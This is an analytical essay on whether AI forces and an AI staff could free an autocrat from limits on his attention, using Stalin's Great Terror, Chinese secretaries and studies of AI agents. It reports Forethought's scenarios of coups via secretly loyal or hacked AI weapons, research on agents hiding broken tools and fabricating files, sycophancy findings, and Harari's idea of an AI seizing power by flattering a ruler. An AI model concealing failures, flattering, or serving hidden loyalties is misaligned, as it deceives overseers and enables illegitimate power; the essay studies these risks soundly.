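If the ruler can handle 60 requests an hour and gets 30, 94% of the launchers are still there when he approves the strike. At 54 requests an hour the share falls to 75%, and at 59 to 33%. A rival whose agents fire as soon as they find a target loses no launchers to delay, though it may hit more schools. The rival could also send five decoys an hour, which would raise the ruler's load from 54 requests to 59 and save more than half of the launchers he would otherwise have hit.

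Delay matters much less when the target can't move. Albergotti's sources say the compound in Minab was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, so another day of checking would have done almost no harm. Delay also matters less when something else limits the pace of strikes. Rudaw, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, but Klare's figures come to an average of about 340 strikes a day. Aircraft, munitions or human approval may have set that pace. If it was aircraft or munitions, commanders could have reviewed targets while they waited, as long as they approved at least 340 a day.

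A ruler can also approve some fast actions before the fighting starts. An incoming missile leaves no time to ask him, but he can decide in peacetime that his air defences should shoot down anything that behaves like one. Such a rule can still be dangerous near an airport, where the defences could mistake an airliner for a missile. He can reserve for himself decisions that are rare and can wait, such as whether to invade a neighbour. His army might need weeks to assemble at the border, so taking a night to decide would hardly delay the invasion.

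## Holding armed force compared with governing a country

A ruler could run much of an army the way he runs his air defences, with a few standing rules and a few rare decisions he keeps for himself. Holding on to power by force mostly means preventing things, such as a regiment leaving its barracks without his order or an armed stranger entering the palace. A single prohibition can cover every regiment every day, and a breach is usually obvious.

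Governing means carrying out tasks such as staffing clinics or sharing out river water, and each requires specific decisions on a continuing basis. The results can take years to appear, and people then disagree about whether they are good.

### Two kinds of state power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, drew a related distinction between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example of despotic power is a "Red Queen" who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, "provided the person is at hand", but has trouble reaching people who are out of her sight. A modern tax office has infrastructural power because it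 can find nearly everybody, though it can't punish people at will.

Mann combined the two into four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

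He thought the last two only tended towards their type, and that they had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power. He supported this with a single comparison, that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

According to Mann, infrastructural power grew through techniques such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster communication. AI agents would be another such technique. They could carry a ruler's decisions to every village, but somebody would still have to make those decisions.

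His distinction doesn't exactly match the one between holding force and governing. A ruler who wants to use force on people who are not nearby also needs infrastructural power, as Stalin did in 1937.

### How Stalin started and stopped the Great Terror

On 3 July 1937, Stalin sent 65 regions a telegram that gave them five days to prepare lists of enemies. Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, reports that Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, met Stalin fifteen times over the next four weeks, sometimes for more than three hours. Ezhov's deputy then wrote the detailed instructions, known as Order 00447. If the meetings averaged three hours and dealt with nothing else, Stalin spent 45 hours on the plan, or about a fifth of a second for each of the 767,397 people condemned by the tribunals that carried it out.

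He could spend so little because other people chose the victims. Jansen and Petrov's *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (2002), a biography of Ezhov, describes how the regions first proposed their own numbers of victims. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, reported 41,305 people in his province. Ezhov's order, extracted in translation as *Mass Repressions* (Ezhov, 1937), set the province's quota at 35,000.

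Local NKVD groups drew up lists from card files, made the arrests, and routinely tortured prisoners into confessing. Three-person tribunals called troikas then confirmed the sentences without seeing the accused. One officer recalled presenting 50 to 60 cases to a troika in an hour.

The original quotas allowed for 75,950 executions. Ezhov invited the regions to ask for more, and their police chiefs competed to do so. Omsk province began with a quota of 1,000 executions, and by 10 December its troika had condemned 11,050 people to death. On 31 January 1938 the Politburo approved another 48,000 executions nationwide, and local bosses later asked for more, according to the Bukovsky Archive's notes to that decision (2017). In total, the troikas sentenced 386,798 people to death under the order, five times the original figure.

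Jansen and Petrov argue that Moscow stayed in control throughout, because most regions kept to the quotas it granted them. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) similarly gives the regions a "significant, but subordinate, role". Both may be right that Moscow controlled the totals, but Stalin did not know who most of the dead were.

Stalin did choose some victims by name. Jansen and Petrov report that he and a few colleagues approved death sentences for 38,679 members of the party and state elite, about 6% of all the executions of 1937 and 1938. They approved 3,167 on one day, 12 September 1938. Even if Stalin had read the lists for sixteen hours that day, he would have had 18 seconds for each name. Soviet courts and tribunals condemned about 1.34 million people for political crimes in those two years. If he had worked a chief executive's hours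 and spent ten minutes on each case, he would have needed about 72 years to judge them all.

For one part of the Terror, officials in Moscow did try to approve every case. In the campaigns against people with supposed ties to Poland, Germany and other foreign countries, regional police sent albums of cases to the capital every ten days. The officials barely read the files, often getting through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening, yet some decisions still took months to come back. In September 1938 the Politburo gave up and handed the decisions to regional troikas, which condemned 93,137 people by the beginning of November.

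Stopping the Terror was much simpler. A directive of 15 November 1938 halted the troikas' work, and a resolution two days later abolished them. Executions had averaged 1,400 a day until then, according to Gregory in *Russia's re-Stalinization*. A commission drafted the resolution, and Jansen and Petrov say that Stalin delayed it for a month so that the police could finish the operations first. Gregory and Harrison therefore simplify slightly when they say that he stopped the Terror with a single memorandum.

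The order to stop required no lists, quotas or local knowledge, because everyone had to do the same thing. Disobedience was also easy to spot. The Crimean police shot 770 people on 28 and 29 November, when the troikas no longer existed, and the NKVD arrested the local chief in December. Some control loss is therefore possible even with a prohibition, but a ruler can detect it without judging each case.

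### What a coup with AI forces would ask of the ruler

Forethought describes four ways in which someone could seize power with autonomous weapons:

- The army's AI systems might obey a head of state even when the orders are illegal, because their designers never settled whether the law or the leader comes first.
- Someone might have made the systems secretly loyal to one person, perhaps by way of earlier AI systems that helped to design them.
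- A person with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over some of the systems and disable others.
- A company head or an official could have AI and robots design and build a private army before anyone noticed.

The plotters in Forethought's illustrative scenarios give very few orders. In one, the head of a government AI project has combat robots surround the White House and then declares himself head of state, while the generals find they can't override the robots. In another, a president hacks his own army's robots, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature.

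A plotter can seize power with a small part of the army. Forethought cites coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana because other forces did not intervene. Most of the army only has to stay out of the way, and a ruler can arrange that with a single order not to intervene.

Forethought doesn't estimate how much of the plotter's time this would take. If he plans with an AI adviser for ten hours a week over a year, and then makes 50 decisions on the day itself at ten minutes each, he spends about 510 hours, or a sixth of a chief executive's working year. If he then spends an hour a day on security, he uses about 12% of his working time to stay in power.

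These numbers are guesses, and they depend on the adviser doing most of the work, including choosing which buildings to seize and whom to arrest. The plotter would therefore be delegating much of his own coup. Forethought also wrote its scenarios to show how a coup could succeed. In a real coup, half of the robots might refuse, and the plotter would suddenly have many decisions to make.

Governing a country takes many more decisions than holding armed force, and keeps requiring them. Gregory and Harrison count almost 4,000 published decrees and more than 28,000 secret ones from the Soviet leadership from 1930 through 1941. That is about seven a day, even though producers still made most of the decisions about who got what.

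### Rulers who want only money and obedience

A ruler who doesn't care how the country fares can leave most of this work undone. Some autocracies that live on oil or similar income come close to doing so. A ruler who lives on oil mainly has to hold the wells, a port and the capital, while a state that taxes farms and shops has to know roughly what each of them earns.

Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in a coup in 1979 and was still president more than forty years later. From the 1990s, foreign companies pumped the country's offshore oil and paid his government for it. Moroccan soldiers guarded him for years. Public services stayed poor for a country with so much income, but he stayed in power.

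A ruler who lived on taxes from AI companies and had robots to guard him would need neither the foreign engineers nor the Moroccans.

Cases like this are only weak evidence about rulers' attention. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours such rulers work, and a ruler who answers to no one may still be busy. Oil doesn't make neglect inevitable, since several Gulf monarchies use their oil revenue to pay for extensive public services.

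### What an AI army would still need from its ruler

Human soldiers can betray a ruler, but unlike AI systems, they don't need new software. Forethought expects AI to speed up military research so much that armies will face intense pressure to deploy new systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, reviewing an army once a year would be like reviewing it once every ten years today.

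Every new version also gives its builders a chance to make it loyal to someone else. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a trusted model and checking regularly that nobody has altered it, but the fingerprint can't show whether the model was loyal to begin with. Forethought's other safeguards include buying from several developers, having several people review the code, and dividing control over the weapons. These would all give other people some control over the army, and the ruler wanted AI forces in order to avoid that. He could have AI agents inspect each update instead, but they might share its flaws.

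The ruler could probably spare the time, since spending a full 62.5-hour week on each of four updates a year would take 8% of a chief executive's working hours. It is less clear what he would learn unless he were a very good engineer.

A successful attack could also be far more complete than a mutiny. Forethought warns that military systems designed in a hurry by one project's AI may reuse much of the same software, so a few vulnerabilities could let an attacker compromise most of them. Success is not easy to see in this case, because an army that a rival has already hacked looks the same on parade as one that will obey.

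The ruler also has to say who the enemy is. His robots can guard a gate with little guidance, but if he orders them to put down rebels, they have to decide whether striking miners with dynamite are rebels. Forethought notes that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool, for example with false reports of recent events. An opponent could try to persuade them that the ruler's bodyguards had mutinied.

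Stalin dealt with this problem by accepting mistakes. Ezhov told his regional chiefs that it didn't much matter if they shot an extra thousand people. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) argues that when a dictator has poor information about his enemies, it is rational for him to kill and imprison people he knows may be harmless. AI with access to everyone's messages could tell people apart far better than the NKVD could with its card files. But better records don't determine who counts as an enemy. Ezhov's order listed nine categories, which Gregory thinks could include practically anyone who had belonged to another party, been active in a church or returned from abroad.

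Careless repression can also weaken the force a ruler depends on. The Harris School of Public Policy's *Professor Konstantin Sonin Sheds Light on Purges During Joseph Stalin's Great Terror* describes a study of Soviet generals which found that Stalin's purges largely removed promising young officers. These officers might have become rivals, but Stalin then had to fight the Second World War without them.

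Someone also has to watch the people or machines that decide who counts as an enemy. In the autumn of 1938, Stalin spent more than two hours on a complaint by the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the NKVD had invented evidence against him. In November he spent nine hours, over two night meetings, on Ezhov's failings as head of the NKVD. AI agents without careers or friends to protect would need less supervision, though the ruler would have to be sure that they had neither.

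### When neglect becomes dangerous

Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for more than thirty years. The country had copper, cobalt and diamonds, and he governed it very little. Soldiers who had not been paid properly looted the capital in 1991 and 1993. When rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda marched across the country in 1996 and 1997, much of his army fled or looted instead of fighting, and he lost power.

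AI soldiers would not loot for lack of pay. They would still need electricity, spare parts and chips, so a ruler who let the power stations decay would eventually weaken his own army. Hungry people might sabotage the power lines, and a foreign government might arm them. He would then have to deal with the problems he had ignored, probably in a hurry.

A ruler might order his forces to shoot anyone who came near a power line. Giving the order would take a minute of his time, and it could work for years, though it would do terrible harm to the people who lived nearby. A ruler who governs badly therefore has to deal with the results only when they damage something he needs or strengthen someone who can threaten him.

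Even with these additions, the attention bottleneck limits governing more tightly than it limits holding armed force. The difference is greatest when the ruler only wants his forces to guard a few places. It shrinks when he sends them to find particular people among millions, because he then needs the same kind of detailed local knowledge that a government needs to feed a population.

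## Letting an AI staff decide what the ruler sees

A ruler could ask AI to gather that local knowledge and deal with nearly all of it for him. One system would read every report, give him a short summary each day, predict what he would want done about everything else, and direct the agents that did it. This is the strongest proposal for removing the attention bottleneck, because it covers reading, deciding and supervising at once. But nearly everything he knew about his country would then come from that one system.

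### The case for an AI staff

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes this for companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned and send out new, specialised ones. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

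Applied to a ruler, the argument has four premises:

- Copies of one system share aims and memory, so they don't fight over budgets or garble each other's messages.
- They don't tire or scheme for office. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that tireless AI agents would rival a skilled workforce and in effect turn capital into labour.
- They can model the ruler closely enough to decide as he would.
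- One trusted system can therefore replace many lieutenants, each of whom he would have had to watch.

If all four are true, the number of hours a ruler has hardly matters.

However, the chief executive in Patel's essay is an AI. The humans are the shareholders, and Patel concedes in a footnote that their principal-agent problem would get worse, because the AI staff would know everything and the shareholders would know roughly nothing. A human ruler would be in the shareholders' position. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automation, describes a similar outcome, in which many companies keep a human board but have effectively no humans in management. Shareholders can at least look at the profits, and Patel expects markets to keep correcting firms whose plans go wrong, but a ruler has no figure like profit for judging a ministry.

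### Secretaries who chose what the leader read

Stalin's secretary, Alexander Poskrebyshev, ran an office that chose which letters from ordinary citizens Stalin saw. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk reconstructs its work in *Letters to Stalin*. In 1931 probably just over 20,000 letters arrived, and about 50 a month reached Stalin. By 1939 the office was planning for fifteen staff "readers", who could have read 200,000 letters a year at ten minutes each. After the war Poskrebyshev made the final selection himself. He passed on about ten letters a month in 1945 and 1946, and about two a month in 1951 and 1952.

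Khlevniuk doubts that the aides were pushing an agenda, since they had nothing to gain and much to lose. They chose letters that interested Stalin. He got questions about Marxist theory, greetings, requests from people who said they had once met him, and proposals for inventions, including an anonymous offer of "death rays" from Egypt. The June 1952 selection contained one letter, in which a dean complained of theoretical disarray among psychologists. Many people wrote that year about failing farms and empty shops, but most of their letters went to other officials, and Stalin saw only short notes on some of them.

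An AI staff could easily repeat this failure, because Poskrebyshev's office failed even though it was loyal and understood Stalin well. A system trained to predict which letters Stalin would want to read would have sent him the one about psychologists. He would have needed a system that showed him what he ought to know, and his past reactions were a poor guide to that.

Better letters might not have helped much either. Late in 1952, a party official at a provincial railway station complained in a letter that the shops were short of even rye bread. The letter reached Stalin, the leadership discussed it, and a commission then proposed paying farmers more. Khlevniuk says the commission's work came to nothing, mainly because Stalin opposed easing the tax burden on peasants.

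Other secretaries did have purposes of their own. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Mishu in Chinese Politics* (Li and Pye, 1992) describes the aides, called mishu, who process Chinese leaders' documents, draft their papers and suggest policy options. Tian Jiaying, one of Mao's mishu, reportedly left Mao's remarks about Peng Dehuai out of a speech he was editing. At Liu Shaoqi's request, Tian also suggested to Mao that production quotas be assigned to individual households. Mao was suspicious and asked whether this was Tian's own view. According to Tian's admirers, he never admitted that the idea came from Liu.

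Even a completely honest AI staff might be unable to answer Mao's question, because it might not know which part of its training had given it a view.

The Chinese Communist Party's General Office now does this work on a much larger scale. *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office* reports that the regional office in Guangxi, which has about 50 million people, may normally send up only two items of information a day. The party evidently worries about what this filtering leaves out. By 2017 it had more than 200 "reporting points" in local departments, companies and schools that could bypass the usual channels. Leaders also have private correspondents whose letters the secretarial staff may not open. One is a farmer Xi Jinping met while governing Zhejiang, who is said to still write to him.

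The party also has reason to worry about its gatekeepers. Ling Jihua, who ran the General Office from 2007 to 2012, allegedly tried to tap other leaders' phones. Investigators reportedly found 2,700 of the office's confidential documents at his home. These are accusations against a politician who had already fallen from power, but they show how much someone in that job could collect. An AI system might lack Ling's political ambition, but it would have at least as much access as he did, and the people who administered it might too.

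### Choosing the options

Whoever chooses the options can largely make the decision, even if the ruler always picks the one he likes best. This is called agenda control. Suppose there are ten possible policies, and an aide shows the ruler three. If the aide wants the policy the ruler ranks eighth, the aide can show it alongside the ninth and tenth. The ruler will pick the eighth and may feel that he had a real choice. The aide can get any policy adopted this way except the ruler's bottom two. The ruler would do better with three policies picked at random, since the best of them would on average rank between his second and third choices.

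A loyal staff that knew how the ruler ranked all ten options would include his favourite among the three it showed him, so he would lose nothing. The other two would be useful only for checking whether the staff had judged his preferences correctly. That check would be weak, because he couldn't compare the three with the seven he didn't see.

The ruler contributes an even smaller share of the choice when there are more possible policies. If the staff narrows 1,000 policies down to three, it supplies more than eight of the ten bits of information in the choice, and the ruler supplies at most 1.6.

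The staff also decides which questions reach the ruler. If it leaves the eastern drains off the list, he doesn't get to choose among three plans for them.

### Mistakes the ruler can't see

A ruler can notice some of his staff's mistakes, such as an absurd harvest figure, two summaries that contradict each other, or a proposal he would never have made. But he can't notice a missing report or an option that nobody listed unless he hears of it some other way. A summary can therefore mislead him by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

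This difference affects what the staff learns from him. Suppose it sends him 20 items a day, and he complains about the five that wasted his time. He never complains about an item he didn't receive. A system that learns from his complaints will send him fewer and fewer items, and the complaints will stop. He may take the lack of complaints as proof that the filter has improved.

A summary can even describe a document that the agent never read. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that the models could not properly complete, for example because the tool for opening a file was broken. When the tool was broken, Kimi-K2 answered without reporting the problem in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1, the best model, did so in 27.5%. In other tasks, some agents failed to download a file, wrote a fake version and based their answer on it.

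These are 2025 models, and current ones may be more honest. But Guo and colleagues found that strict output formats made such concealment much more common, and that instructions against it helped only a little. A ruler who insists on one page under fixed headings is imposing a strict format, so he should at least include a heading for documents the staff could not read.

### Agreeing with the ruler

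AI models also tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that didn't deserve simple agreement. They measured how often a model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised this rate by seven percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference.

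The user's openness to disagreement mattered more. Without any profile, models wrongly went along with 34% of messages that showed little openness, compared with 14% of those that showed the most. The users were invented, so these are not rates for real conversations. But models would presumably go along with a ruler known for punishing critics at a rate near the high end of that range.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Agreement increased most when models had a stored profile of the user, for example by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately. This is a problem for the AI staff, because knowing the ruler well enough to decide for him could also make it more likely to echo him.

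Newer models resist some kinds of pressure well. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine current models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, by having them estimate figures in a company's accounts for an auditor. In one case the company had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, the auditors expected $1.95 million, and the documents supported $1.4 million. A senior partner, a colleague or the company's finance chief then objected without evidence. No model yielded significantly when the finance chief wanted a lower figure, and only two yielded significantly to the partner. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the auditor, nearly all the models reported this to someone more senior.

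This is the best evidence that an AI staff could stand up to a ruler, but it comes from auditing, which has explicit standards for such cases. Wang found that the models behaved differently from one another where professional rules left room for judgment, and most political questions leave such room. The models could also report the pressure to someone higher in the firm, while a ruler's staff would have nobody above him to tell.

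Resistance can also depend on wording. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat or competing job offers. Many newer models became less likely to agree when the user ended with "right?". But when the user said "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Agreeing was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but a ruler who announced his preference first would learn little from his AI staff's agreement.

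The ruler could reduce sycophancy by changing how he asks for advice. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models gave in much less to a mistaken opinion when the prompt attributed it to someone else, so he could present his own plan as a governor's. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models tested.

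*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) measures sycophancy as the gap between a model's independent judgment and what it tells the user. A ruler could make the same comparison by also putting his question to a copy of the model that doesn't know who is asking. But these remedies work only when he asks a question, and the daily summary mostly covers things he hasn't thought to ask about. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) warns that a sycophantic agent may pass on only the information that fits the user's view.

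### Predicting one person's decisions

To test how well AI can predict an individual, researchers have built "digital twins", models meant to answer new questions as that person would. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins based on more than 500 answers per person predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

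*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers divide a twin's accuracy by how often the person gives the same answer when asked again, because people aren't fully consistent either. The twins scored about 88% by that measure, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

If a ruler's staff did equally well, it would get about 5,300 of 18,750 decisions a year wrong. The ruler would decide about 3,400 of them differently if he faced them again, so some of the staff's apparent mistakes would only reflect his inconsistency. Decisions of state are very different from survey answers, but a ruler leaves a much longer record than a survey respondent, which should help the staff.

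A model may also score high without knowing an individual well, because people agree on many things. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, found that models often had low average errors because they stayed close to what people in general would answer. Rulers are unusual people, and their staff would most need to know where they differ from others. For example, a model that guessed what most leaders would do with scarce grain in 1932 would not have sent extra to Georgia.

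### What it costs to check the staff

A ruler can check his staff's choices by reading some of the original documents himself and by comparing those choices with another system's. Suppose 200,000 letters arrive each year, as may have happened in Stalin's office in the late 1930s. If he spends two hours a week reading letters drawn at random, at ten minutes each, he will read 600 in a 50-week year. If the staff has wrongly withheld 1% of all letters, he will find about six of them, which is enough for him to see that something is wrong with the filter. But if only one letter warns of a plot, he has a 0.3% chance of reading it.

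The ruler also has to make sure that the sample is random and the letters are originals. If the AI staff runs the archive and draws the sample, he is relying on the staff's help to check the staff.

The ruler could have a second system read everything and make its own selection. Suppose it and the AI staff each pick 20 items a day and agree on 15. Ten items would then appear in only one selection, and checking them for ten minutes each would take the ruler 100 minutes a day. To test how well the staff predicts his decisions, he could also decide 300 cases before seeing its predictions, which would measure its accuracy to within about five percentage points.

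| Check | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Reading 600 letters at random | 100 |
| Comparing two selections every working day | 417 |
| Deciding 300 cases before seeing the prediction | 50 |

The 567 hours are nearly two-thirds of the 875 that the average chief executive in Porter and Nohria's study spent outside meetings. If the ruler compared the selections only one day a week, the total would fall to about 233 hours. He would have time for that, but he would miss most of the differences. If the two systems made correlated errors, the second would also miss many of the things the first missed.

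Planting letters would take less work. The ruler could have someone post a few invented reports of famine from distant villages and see whether they reached him. But the AI staff might recognize the reports as tests, and he would learn only whether it passed on the kinds of news he had thought to invent.

### Who builds and maintains the system

The people who train an AI staff influence what the ruler hears, sometimes without meaning to. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used such rules to train copies of a small model. Copies trained to show these values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the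 time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite values.

The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. But a ruler who asked his engineers for a supportive staff could get a slightly more flattering one, and he and the engineers might not notice.

Engineers could also deliberately use the system to influence the ruler. A good model of him would help anyone who wanted something from him. With such a model of Mao, Yao Wenyuan could have privately tested a thousand wordings of his warning against "empiricism" and submitted the one most likely to be approved.

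Replacing the AI staff would be harder than replacing a secretary. After Ling's arrest, the authorities removed people linked to him from the General Office, and Xi relied on Li Zhanshu, a former colleague, to regain control of it. A ruler could switch to another developer's AI, but the new system would depend on the old one's records of what the government had been doing. If the old system had left something out, the new one might never find it.

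In a passage reposted in Newwz Space's *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says he thinks an AI could most easily seize power by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". The Roman emperor Tiberius had retired to Capri, and Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what reached him there. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent a trusted slave with a letter warning him that Sejanus was plotting against him. If an AI staff had handled all of Tiberius's post, it would have handled that letter too.
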